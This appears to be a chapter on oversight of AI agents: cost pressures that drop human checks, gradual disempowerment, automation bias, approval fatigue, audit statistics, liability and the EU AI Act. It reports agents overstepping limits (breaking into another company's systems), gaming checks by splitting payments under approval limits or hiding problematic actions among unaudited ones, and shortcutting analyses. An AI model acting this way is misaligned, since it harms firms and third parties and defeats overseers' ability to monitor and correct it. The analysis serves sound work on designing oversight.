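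## Why competition removes human checks and what could keep them

Governments that fear a surprise attack may take people out of military decisions to save minutes. Companies have a more ordinary reason to take people out of theirs, which is to save money. A firm whose agents work unsupervised can undercut a rival that pays someone to check its agents' work, and the rival then has to drop the check or lose customers. This pressure explains why human checks would be removed, a step that the argument from speed leaves out.

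### Cheap agents and expensive checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task in an economy. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) One is the cost of having an agent do the task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The other is the verification cost, which depends on human experts and so falls slowly or not at all. In their model it is

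w × t / S

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about a result comes out, and S is the expert's experience.

A fault in a program may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment in a start-up may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as a cost, as well as the hours spent reading, because somebody has to answer for the result until the outcome is known. Experts can often tell early how something will turn out, which shortens the wait, but they also charge more. If an expert with twice the experience checks twice as fast and charges two and a half times as much per hour, each check costs 25% more.

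Firms use an agent when it costs less than a person, and they check its work if they are willing to pay for the check. Trouble comes from tasks that agents can do cheaply but nobody can afford to check, such as writing a program so large that reviewing every line would cost too much. Catalini and colleagues define the *measurability gap* as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If agents can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points, and at least 20% of the economy's work would go unchecked. The unchecked share could be as high as 50%, because some of the tasks people can afford to check may be ones that agents can't do.

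The model predicts that agents will eventually take on every task while checking lags behind. The prediction about agents is closer to an assumption than a finding, because the model assumes that the cost of using them falls in proportion to computing power, with no lower limit. Whether checking lags depends on the kind of work. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use AI to find mathematical proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Corporate strategy is much harder to check, since an agent can produce good quarterly figures for years before its plan fails.

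### One firm's decision

Suppose a task is worth 100 to a firm and an agent can do it for 1. The agent makes a serious error 5% of the time, and each error does 1,000 of harm, so the average harm is 50 per task. The firm bears a fifth of this, or 10, and other people bear the rest. A human check costs 40 and catches every error.

| | What the firm earns | What society gains |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 − 1 − 10 = 89 | 100 − 1 − 50 = 49 |
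| Check | 100 − 1 − 40 = 59 | 100 − 1 − 40 = 59 |

The firm skips the check because it would spend 40 to save itself 10. It would check only if it bore at least 80% of the harm, since 80% of 50 is 40. In general, a firm checks when

s × p × h ≥ c

where s is its share of the harm, p is the error rate, h is the harm per error and c is the cost of the check. Society gains from the check whenever p × h is greater than c.

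A conscientious owner might accept 59 instead of 89, but competition makes that hard to sustain. Each task costs the firm 11 without the check and 41 with it, including the harm it expects to pay for. If customers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, a rival that skips the check can charge 30, earn 19 per task and take all the careful firm's business.

Not every missing check is a market failure. Once errors fall below 4%, the average harm is less than the 40 that a check costs, so society is also better off without it. This firm stops checking once errors fall below 20%, because it bears only a fifth of the harm. Between 4% and 20%, it skips a check that would be worth its cost. Better agents solve the problem only if their error rate falls below 4% and firms don't respond by giving them tasks where an error does more damage.

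The example also assumes that the firm knows its exact error rate. A real firm learns its error rate largely by checking, so a firm that stops checking may not notice when it should start again.

### How a society runs short of checkers

Catalini and colleagues call human supervision of agents "dynamically unstable" because automation itself makes checking more expensive over time. People learn to spot bad work by doing the work. When agents take over the tasks that firms used to give to beginners, fewer beginners become experts who can check the agents. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop.

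In this model, experience grows with the time people spend on such work and fades at a fixed rate. If it fades by 5% a year and people spend half their working time on tasks that build it, experience settles at 0.5/0.05, or 10 units. If agents leave people only a tenth of their time for such tasks, it eventually settles at 2, and each check costs five times as much. But experience takes about 14 years to fall halfway to that level, and by then a check costs only two thirds more than at the start. Firms would have time to respond, but they might not see the need while people who trained under the old system are still at work.

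Some evidence suggests that the loss of junior jobs has begun. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated where AI mostly replaces people's work, while employment held steady or grew where AI mostly assists people. These figures measure employment, so they don't show that young workers are learning less. A study of robotic surgery that Catalini and colleagues also cite addresses training more directly. It found that when robots left trainee surgeons with less to do, the trainees had to pick up essential skills outside their normal training.

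Experts who still have jobs face what Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse. When a lawyer corrects an agent's contract, the correction becomes training data for the next agent, which will need less of her help. Lawyers as a group might gain by withholding their knowledge, but any lawyer who refuses the work loses the fee to one who accepts it. This is bad for lawyers but may be good for clients if the next agent makes fewer mistakes. It threatens oversight only if agents' ability to produce work that looks right to an expert improves faster than their ability to get it right.

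Practice on simulated work could replace some of the lost experience, as flight simulators do for pilots. In the example above, people would have to spend 40% of their working time on it to keep their experience at its old level. Firms have little reason to pay for that if their trainees can leave for a competitor. Catalini and colleagues add that an agent can learn any task a computer can simulate perfectly, so simulators work best for skills that people will soon have little need for.

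### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended this concern from firms to whole societies. They called it *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of people's influence over the institutions that govern their lives. Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies have needed them as workers and customers. People could strike, emigrate or refuse to carry out an order, so even leaders who cared little about them had reason to treat them tolerably well. AI could remove that reason by replacing people in these roles.

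80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by a nonprofit that gives career advice, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and spend money and partly because these systems depend on human work.
2. AI systems become better or cheaper at that work, and organisations that adopt them beat those that don't.
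3. The organisations then depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.
4. The problem spreads from one system to another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can still use their wealth to influence governments.
5. People lose influence little by little, perhaps permanently and in the extreme case to the point of extinction.

Competition can remove human checks even if no AI system deceives anyone or disobeys an instruction. The first adopters do well, so others copy them. For instance, a politician wins an election with the help of an AI adviser, and the opposing party then gets one too. Later, a company's board may overrule its AI system and see the share price collapse because the system had the better strategy. The board still has the legal power to decide but can no longer use it without risking heavy losses.

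The reasoning that leads a firm to skip its 40-unit check can also apply to government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, notes that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a problem. But it warns that teams of people and AI could produce work that conflicts with human values and still drive out human-only teams because the mixed teams are more efficient.

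### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people hardly resist in the scenarios described by Kulveit and colleagues and in a related account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would restrain it, such as protest, political movements and changes in what people think of AI. Jedlička considers it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict.

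He is probably right that people will resist, but a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance has the best chance before agents have taken over most of the work. His alternative could also threaten stability. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause. A society might therefore avoid a slow loss of control but suffer a violent political conflict instead.

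A stronger objection is that most people could lose their bargaining power, but not everyone would. If agents reliably do what their owners want, the owners stay in charge and power is concentrated among a few people, who could choose to keep everyone else fed and housed at little cost to themselves. This concentration of power seems more likely than a world where nobody has any influence, at least if agents remain obedient. Competition could still reduce the owners' control, as with the board that would lose too much by overruling its system.

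It is also doubtful that institutions serve people mainly because the institutions need them. Rich democracies spend a great deal on people over 80, who do little paid work and don't fight in wars. They do so because old people can vote and younger people care about them. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only because soldiers and officials obey the results, and that agents may replace both. In that case, the danger would come later, after AI has taken over the police and the army as well as office work.

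80,000 Hours says the likelihood of any of these scenarios is very uncertain. It also says advanced AI systems might help people deal with the problem.

### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such arguments overestimate how quickly organisations give up decisions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to reorganise their buildings and work.

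Narayanan and Kapoor expect particularly slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, because a system that does well in the laboratory can fail in use. One widely used program for predicting sepsis missed about two thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. They also think firms have selfish reasons to keep AI under control, since a system that often goes wrong is bad for business. The worked example assumes that firms bear a fifth of the harm, but Narayanan and Kapoor believe that firms bear more, and that regulators and courts step in where they don't. For example, California suspended the permits of the driverless taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxis the following year.

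The evidence to late 2026 is mixed. Catalini and colleagues cite an estimate that AI can already perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, but firms were visibly using it for skills worth only 2.2%. Governments have also slowed some releases. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models.

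AI companies themselves have adopted AI quickly. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Elsewhere, official policy can understate adoption, because many employees may already use a tool that their company takes years to approve. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who hand work to AI without telling their managers.

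OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack fits both sides of the argument. The company paused its model training, according to Axios, and tightened its rules on alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a firm to learn from such a failure. But OpenAI learned only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. An error that spreads widely enough could do irreversible damage before anyone learns from it.

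The view that agents will be adopted slowly is most convincing for work such as medicine, where people harmed by mistakes are easy to identify and regulators oversee the work, and much less convincing for software, where a firm can deploy an agent in an afternoon. But hospitals run on software, so even one that is slow to adopt agents may depend on code that agents wrote and no person has read.

### Making firms pay for errors

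If firms skip checks because other people bear most of the harm, the obvious remedy is to make the firms pay for it. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The firm in the example would then face an average cost of 50 for each unchecked task, so it would spend 40 on a check.

Many legal systems instead hold a firm liable only if it was careless. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the average harm it would prevent. A firm that skipped a check costing 40 that would prevent 50 in harm would therefore be liable. But a court can apply the test only if someone knows the error rate, and a firm that never checked has no record of it.

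Even strict liability falls short if the firm can't pay. If an error costs 1,000 and the firm has assets of only 200, it again bears just a fifth of the harm and skips the check. Victims also have to discover that an agent harmed them and prove it. If they manage this half the time, the firm bears only half the harm on average, which is still below the 80% needed to make the check worthwhile. Courts would have to award at least 1.6 times the actual damage in successful cases to reach that level.

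Existing law leaves gaps as well. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, and businesses can't use it. A wholesaler that lost money because a supplier's agent made a mistake would have to rely on its contract or other laws.

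Compulsory insurance would help with firms that can't pay. An insurer that expects to pay out 50 for each unchecked task will charge at least that much, and it can charge far less for checked ones. The insurer then has its own reason to find out whether the checks take place. Steam boilers, which often exploded in the nineteenth century, are a good precedent. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured.

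AI agents could be harder to insure than boilers because many agents may fail together. An insurer that covers 1,000 tasks like the one in the example expects to pay about 50,000. If the errors are independent, the bill will seldom be much higher. If one fault in a shared model causes errors in all 1,000 tasks, the bill is 1 million. Insurers would have to hold far larger reserves, exclude such failures or ask the state to cover them.

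Catalini and colleagues expect software companies to sell guaranteed results and compensate customers if the agent fails, which they call "liability-as-a-service". The companies best able to do this would be those with plenty of capital and good records of past errors. That could leave a few large firms guaranteeing most of the economy's important work, and a mistake in how one of them checks agents would then affect all its customers. Catalini and colleagues want governments to require standard incident reports and records of what agents did, because insurers can't price a risk without data. Their case for liability and insurance is theoretical and doesn't show how large the effect on real firms would be.

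### Rules that apply to every competitor

Requiring every firm to keep human checks removes the careful firm's disadvantage. Each task then costs every firm 41, so prices rise, but no firm loses business to a less careful rival. Firms that would like to check may welcome the rule.

The rule needs penalties because skipping the check saves the firm in the example 30 per task, even after subtracting the harm it expects to pay for. If inspectors examine one task in ten, they must fine the firm at least 300 for each missing check to make skipping unprofitable. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared METR's independent monitoring of his company to bank regulation. Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect because serious government penalties back them.

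Rules can also require the wrong thing. Knight Capital's compliance staff had approved its controls a year before they failed. If a rule requires a person's signature, people may sign without reading what they approve. And if agents' errors fall below 4%, a rule that still requires the 40-unit check wastes money, and firms will cite that waste when they lobby against the rule.

Countries compete with each other, as firms do, so a country with strict rules may fear that the work will move abroad. It can partly protect itself by requiring checks on anything sold within its borders, as governments do with imported food and medicines. Those checks help less when the harm doesn't come from something sold there, such as when an agent abroad breaks into a local company's computers. International agreement matters most for dangers like this, and for the development of models that could cause them.

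### The call to pace the frontier

AI companies describe their own race much like the firms in the example. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of rival companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have now signed. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

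The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to want only the option of a pause. The signatories did not specify in the statement what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed it but warned that a bad version could make things worse.

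Some signatories wanted more than the statement called for. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the companies should begin designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped word the statement.

Amodei went further in September with an essay that urged a slowdown and proposed a three-part plan for regulation. Critics doubt both the companies' motives and the effect on China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei had not delayed the sale despite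 his concerns. A slowdown could also benefit the leading company by giving the others less chance to catch up. This conflict of interest is a good reason to keep the companies from writing the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) states in its title an objection that many American officials share. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. This reply holds only to the extent that China depends on American work, and Axios reports that openly available Chinese models are closing the gap. Money is another obstacle, since by Axios' figures about 40% of the value of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI.

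Governments responded with more interest than action. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Gottheimer joined the statement's supporters in Congress and called for mandatory rules, especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), from the lawmakers behind three state laws, called the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all". White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers around the world were still divided in mid-September. That month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue, which is the nearest thing to the international effort the signatories wanted, but it had not begun by mid-November.

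### Slower development and slower agents

Lifland and colleagues define pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a given level of capability. The firm in the worked example would therefore still skip its check, even if governments built everything the statement asks for.

| | Slowing AI development | Slowing deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | When companies may build more capable models | What existing agents may do, and how fast, without a person's approval |
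| Who has to comply | A few AI companies | Every firm that uses agents |
| Why it is hard | Rivals in other countries can carry on | Firms are numerous, and inspectors can't easily see a missing check |
| What happens to the firm in the example | It still saves 30 by skipping the check | It has to pay for the check or face a penalty |

Slower development would still help indirectly. The gap between what agents can do and what people can check would widen more slowly, and courts, insurers and regulators would have more time to learn how today's agents fail. But firms would keep adopting existing models, so the number of unchecked agents could grow throughout a pause.

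The US government's interventions in 2026 delayed the release of finished models to customers, but the companies could keep using their own models for research.

In AI research, slowing the agents and slowing the development of new models are largely the same thing. Anthropic's agents write most of its code, and some of that code goes into building the next model. A rule that a person must understand each important change before the company uses it would therefore slow both. Compliance would also be easier to check than with a rule for every firm, since only a few companies do this work. But each of those companies would lose the most if it followed the rule alone.

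## Human approval and audit of AI agents

A legally required human check may still catch nothing. Knight Capital's systems sent staff 97 emails about a fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The usefulness of a check depends largely on when a person sees the agent's action and how much of it they can understand.

### Approval, veto and audit

Under *approval*, an agent proposes an action and waits for a person to accept it. Under *live supervision*, the agent acts while a person watches and can interrupt. In an *audit*, a person examines a record of the work after the agent finishes.

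| | What the person sees | How long she has | What she can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The proposed action, usually with the agent's own summary | As long as she likes, but the work stops while she decides | She can refuse the action before it has any effect |
| Live supervision with a veto | A stream of steps as the agent takes them | Until the next step, often a few seconds | She can stop what comes next, but not what has already happened |
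| Audit afterwards | The result and a log of the steps | Hours or days | She can reverse some actions and change the agent's permissions |

Approval and live supervision differ most when nobody responds. If the supervisor is away, an agent that needs approval does nothing, while an agent under live supervision carries on unless someone vetoes its actions. A supervisor with a veto must also read quickly. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, a supervisor would have had about twelve seconds to understand one step and block the next.

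In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) add a practice they call steering. Before an agent starts, a person sets its budget and permissions and decides which files it may open. The wholesaler's daily spending cap is an example.

An audit gives reviewers the most time, but there may be far too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. Asking the agents to explain themselves is a poor shortcut because their explanations can be incomplete or wrong. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

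Checking only an agent's result is quicker but can miss a bad method. At a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass. The researchers then found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that its answer was close only because that fly happened to be typical.

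### A clerk with 400 requests a day

Human approval is a real check only if the person can understand what she is approving, has enough time to review it, has the authority to refuse and is not penalized for refusing. If a clerk at a wholesaler receives 400 payment requests from AI agents in an eight-hour day, she has an average of 72 seconds to review each one.

An employee who has to approve 400 payment requests a day from an AI agent cannot check them all properly. Her screen shows the supplier, the amount and the agent's summary, which says that the goods have arrived and the invoice matches the order. If the agent misread the delivery record, the summary repeats the mistake, and she cannot detect it by reading the summary alone. To check properly, she has to open the order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details. This takes four minutes per request, so she can check 120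 in an eight-hour day. She must approve the other 280 on trust or let a queue build up.

Even a conscientious clerk will learn to approve payments if rejecting them has little effect and counts against her. She can formally reject a payment, but if her manager routinely reverses her rejections, she can only delay it. Her firm also ranks clerks by how many requests they clear, and writing up a rejection takes ten minutes, enough time to approve eight other requests. A wrongly rejected payment brings a complaint from the supplier the same afternoon, while a wrongly approved one may go unnoticed for months.

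*Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* (McClune, 2026) argues that workplaces often penalise people for overriding AI systems, even though the law calls for a person who can do so. It also cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading.

The wholesaler could hire three more clerks so that there is time to check all 400 requests. It could also improve the screen to show the quantities ordered, delivered and invoiced side by side, taken directly from the firm's records. A check might then take one minute, and a single clerk could keep up. Passi and Singh give a real example of such a display. One of the biologists plots the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate, so he can see within seconds whether an analysis has gone badly wrong. But if an agent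 shifts every label by one video frame, the plot still looks fine. Similarly, the clerk's new screen would reveal a missing pallet but not a fraudulent change of bank details.

Passi and Singh find that companies building agents tend to provide buttons for intervening but neglect the information people need to use them well. These buttons are much easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done.

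### Automation bias before AI agents

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports or recommends even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists studied it in aviation decades before language models.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. The instruments were fully reliable, and the students knew it. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Professional pilots made similar errors in related experiments.

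In a follow-up study in 2000, two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, but they still overlooked events that the aid had missed.

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30%. A good agent's errors are therefore easier to miss than a bad one's, because a reviewer may go weeks without seeing a serious error. Fewer errors still go unnoticed with the good agent if its error rate falls by a larger factor than the reviewer's miss rate rises. For example, if an agent makes a fifth as many errors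 and the share missed rises from 7% to 30%, slightly fewer errors go unnoticed than before.

### What people catch when they supervise coding agents

In its manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

Reviewers can approve nearly every command an AI agent proposes and still be paying attention. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objects to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch would show whether they are paying attention or approving out of habit.

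Anthropic tested whether people reviewing an AI agent's permission requests would refuse a dangerous one. At some point in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, the request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain all of that decline, since testers who clicked quickly would also have reached 50 requests sooner.

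Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. It published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care with files they could lose. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but real users would have to be several times as attentive as the testers for routine approval to be a strong safeguard.

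Users are much more willing to object to plans than to requests to run a command. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Part of the difference is that people reject plans as a matter of taste, or to add a detail they forgot. But plans also describe the work at a level people care about, and they come up far less often than command requests.

Many users have stopped approving individual commands. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, which draws on an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also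 interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving each action to supervising the agent as it works, which may be a sensible use of their time. However, the interruption figures don't show how many dangerous actions users prevented.

### How supervising agents can weaken supervisors

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents erodes the skills it requires. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as machines do more, so they are least prepared for the emergencies they are still employed to handle.

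Their argument runs in four steps:

1. An agent asks for so many approvals that people stop reading the requests closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.
2. People who no longer do the work themselves lose track of what the agent is doing and, over time, the skill to judge it.
3. Companies treat approvals as a sign of good work and use them to train the next version of the agent.
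4. The new agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, and people read them even less closely.

The evidence is strongest for approval fatigue, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it. Loss of skill is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but the study didn't measure whether those people got worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility. It would be hard to detect from outside, because approvals would rise whether the agent had improved or only become more persuasive.

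One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and the person is expected to authorise each step as it goes. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The reply is fair, but experienced Claude Code users have already adapted how they supervise the agent. Nobody has shown whether this makes them better at catching errors.

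Another objection is that well-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future progress, and that people need protection from today's agents. They add that training on human ratings may make the problem worse, since people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when these make them less sceptical.

Some of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies change how a person decides. For example, a clerk reviewing a payment could record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. Others change her job by adding breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. Breaks and rotation don't depend on how alert she feels, so they still help when her judgement is failing. The person who checks an agent's work should also not gain when it passes. But users may dislike tools that slow them down, and Mitchell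 and colleagues call for more research on how well such remedies work with agents.

### Where to spend attention

Since people can't examine everything, a firm should use its reviewers where a mistake would cost most and be hardest to undo.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Let the agent act and audit a random sample | Let the agent act up to a fixed limit and audit a larger sample |
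| High stakes | Let the agent act, then check the result before anything depends on it | Require approval from someone with the time and knowledge to judge |

Suppose 20 of the clerk's 400 daily requests are serious, such as large payments or payments to a new bank account. If she spends twelve minutes on each, they take four hours. She lets the other 380 go through and audits 5% of them at random, or 19 a day. At six minutes each, this takes just under two hours. Instead of clicking through approvals for eight hours, she now spends about six hours checking requests carefully and has two hours left for busy spells.

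If payments under $1,000 need no approval, an agent trying to finish a task may split a $20,000 payment into forty smaller ones, so the limit has to apply to the daily total for each supplier. Price is also a poor guide to stakes, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police showed. Requiring approval before an agent contacts any outside organisation would have covered that tip, but if the agent sends hundreds of routine emails a day, the clerk would again have too many requests to review carefully.

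Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing related actions in batches, so that a person can judge a complete piece of work without being interrupted at every step. This suits reversible work such as unreleased code. Approving plans has similar advantages, but an agent may not follow its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The fruit-fly agent shows the risk, since it didn't follow the simple and sensible method available for its task. Someone still has to compare a sample of finished work with the plans.

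### What random audits can find

Let s be the share of actions that reviewers audit, chosen at random, and let m be the number of violations. Each violation escapes the audit with probability 1−s, so all of them escape with probability (1−s)^m. If reviewers recognise every violation they see, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1−s)^m

| Violations (m) | Chance of catching at least one at a 1% audit rate | At a 5% audit rate |
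|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Auditing a random 1% of actions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 300 violations, whether there are 30,000 actions in total or 30 million. But reviewers would have to examine 300 actions in the first case and 300,000 in the second.

Reviewers recognise only a share r of the violations they examine, so the effective audit rate is r times the nominal rate s. With r at 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, the chance of catching at least one of 300 violations falls from 95% to about 34%. Getting back to 95% would take more than seven times as many audits. A reviewer reading through a log should do better than a programmer just interrupted by a permission request, but a firm shouldn't assume that r is close to 1.

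A firm can estimate r by planting known errors. If it plants 50 in a month and the clerk catches 30, r is about 60% for errors of that kind. Planting also makes errors more common, which should make her more alert if Wolfe's results carry over to this work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a break or retraining after a run of missed errors. They warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results to judge employees' performance. If that happens, clerks will try to spot the planted errors and may miss the real ones.

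The selection must also be unpredictable. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict which actions its supervisor will skip could place problematic ones among them. The firm should therefore choose which actions to audit only after the agent has taken them, and the agent should have no access to the choice.

Random audits work well against a fault that repeats, such as an agent adding the same wrong tax to every invoice, but they don't find it quickly. At an audit rate of 1%, the first error a reviewer sees is, on average, the 100th to occur. The audit limits the damage only if the firm can correct the earlier errors or afford the losses from them.

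An audit of 1% of actions has a 1% chance of finding a single irreversible act. Auditing every action makes discovery certain if the reviewer recognises the act, but only after it has happened. If an agent deletes the only copy of a hospital's records, even a perfect audit can't recover them. Requiring approval beforehand could prevent the deletion, as could denying the agent permission to delete anything. Denying permission is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

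### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the technology policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies do harm by making it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person when something goes wrong.

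Passi and Singh use the existing term "moral crumple zones" for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who says too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it.

A weak human check is better than none if nothing else changes, but it can also lead an agency to use the AI system more. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, 86.4% get through, and the benefit disappears once the agency uses the system for 16% more cases than it would have without reviewers. An agency could easily expand its use that much if having a reviewer is what makes the system politically acceptable.

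Mitchell and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that people supervise badly partly because companies design agents and jobs badly, so better design should improve supervision. This is plausible for the clerk, whose problems are mostly her workload and her screen. It is less convincing when no reviewer could understand the decision, or when good supervision would cost more than the system saves.

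People affected by a decision also need somebody who can reverse it. If an algorithm wrongly stops a family's benefits, an official who can restore them is valuable even if she misses most errors in routine review. The family can point her to their case and give her evidence the algorithm never had. This is a good argument for appeals, but it doesn't justify relying on routine review by an official who approves 400 decisions a day.

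Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. He does not propose removing people. His proposal would rightly put the burden of proof on the agency. An agency could meet part of that burden by planting errors during a trial and publishing how many its staff caught. If they caught only 13.6%, the agency could no longer present staff approval as a serious safeguard.

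### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, gives the current wording. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which companies must design so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

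- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

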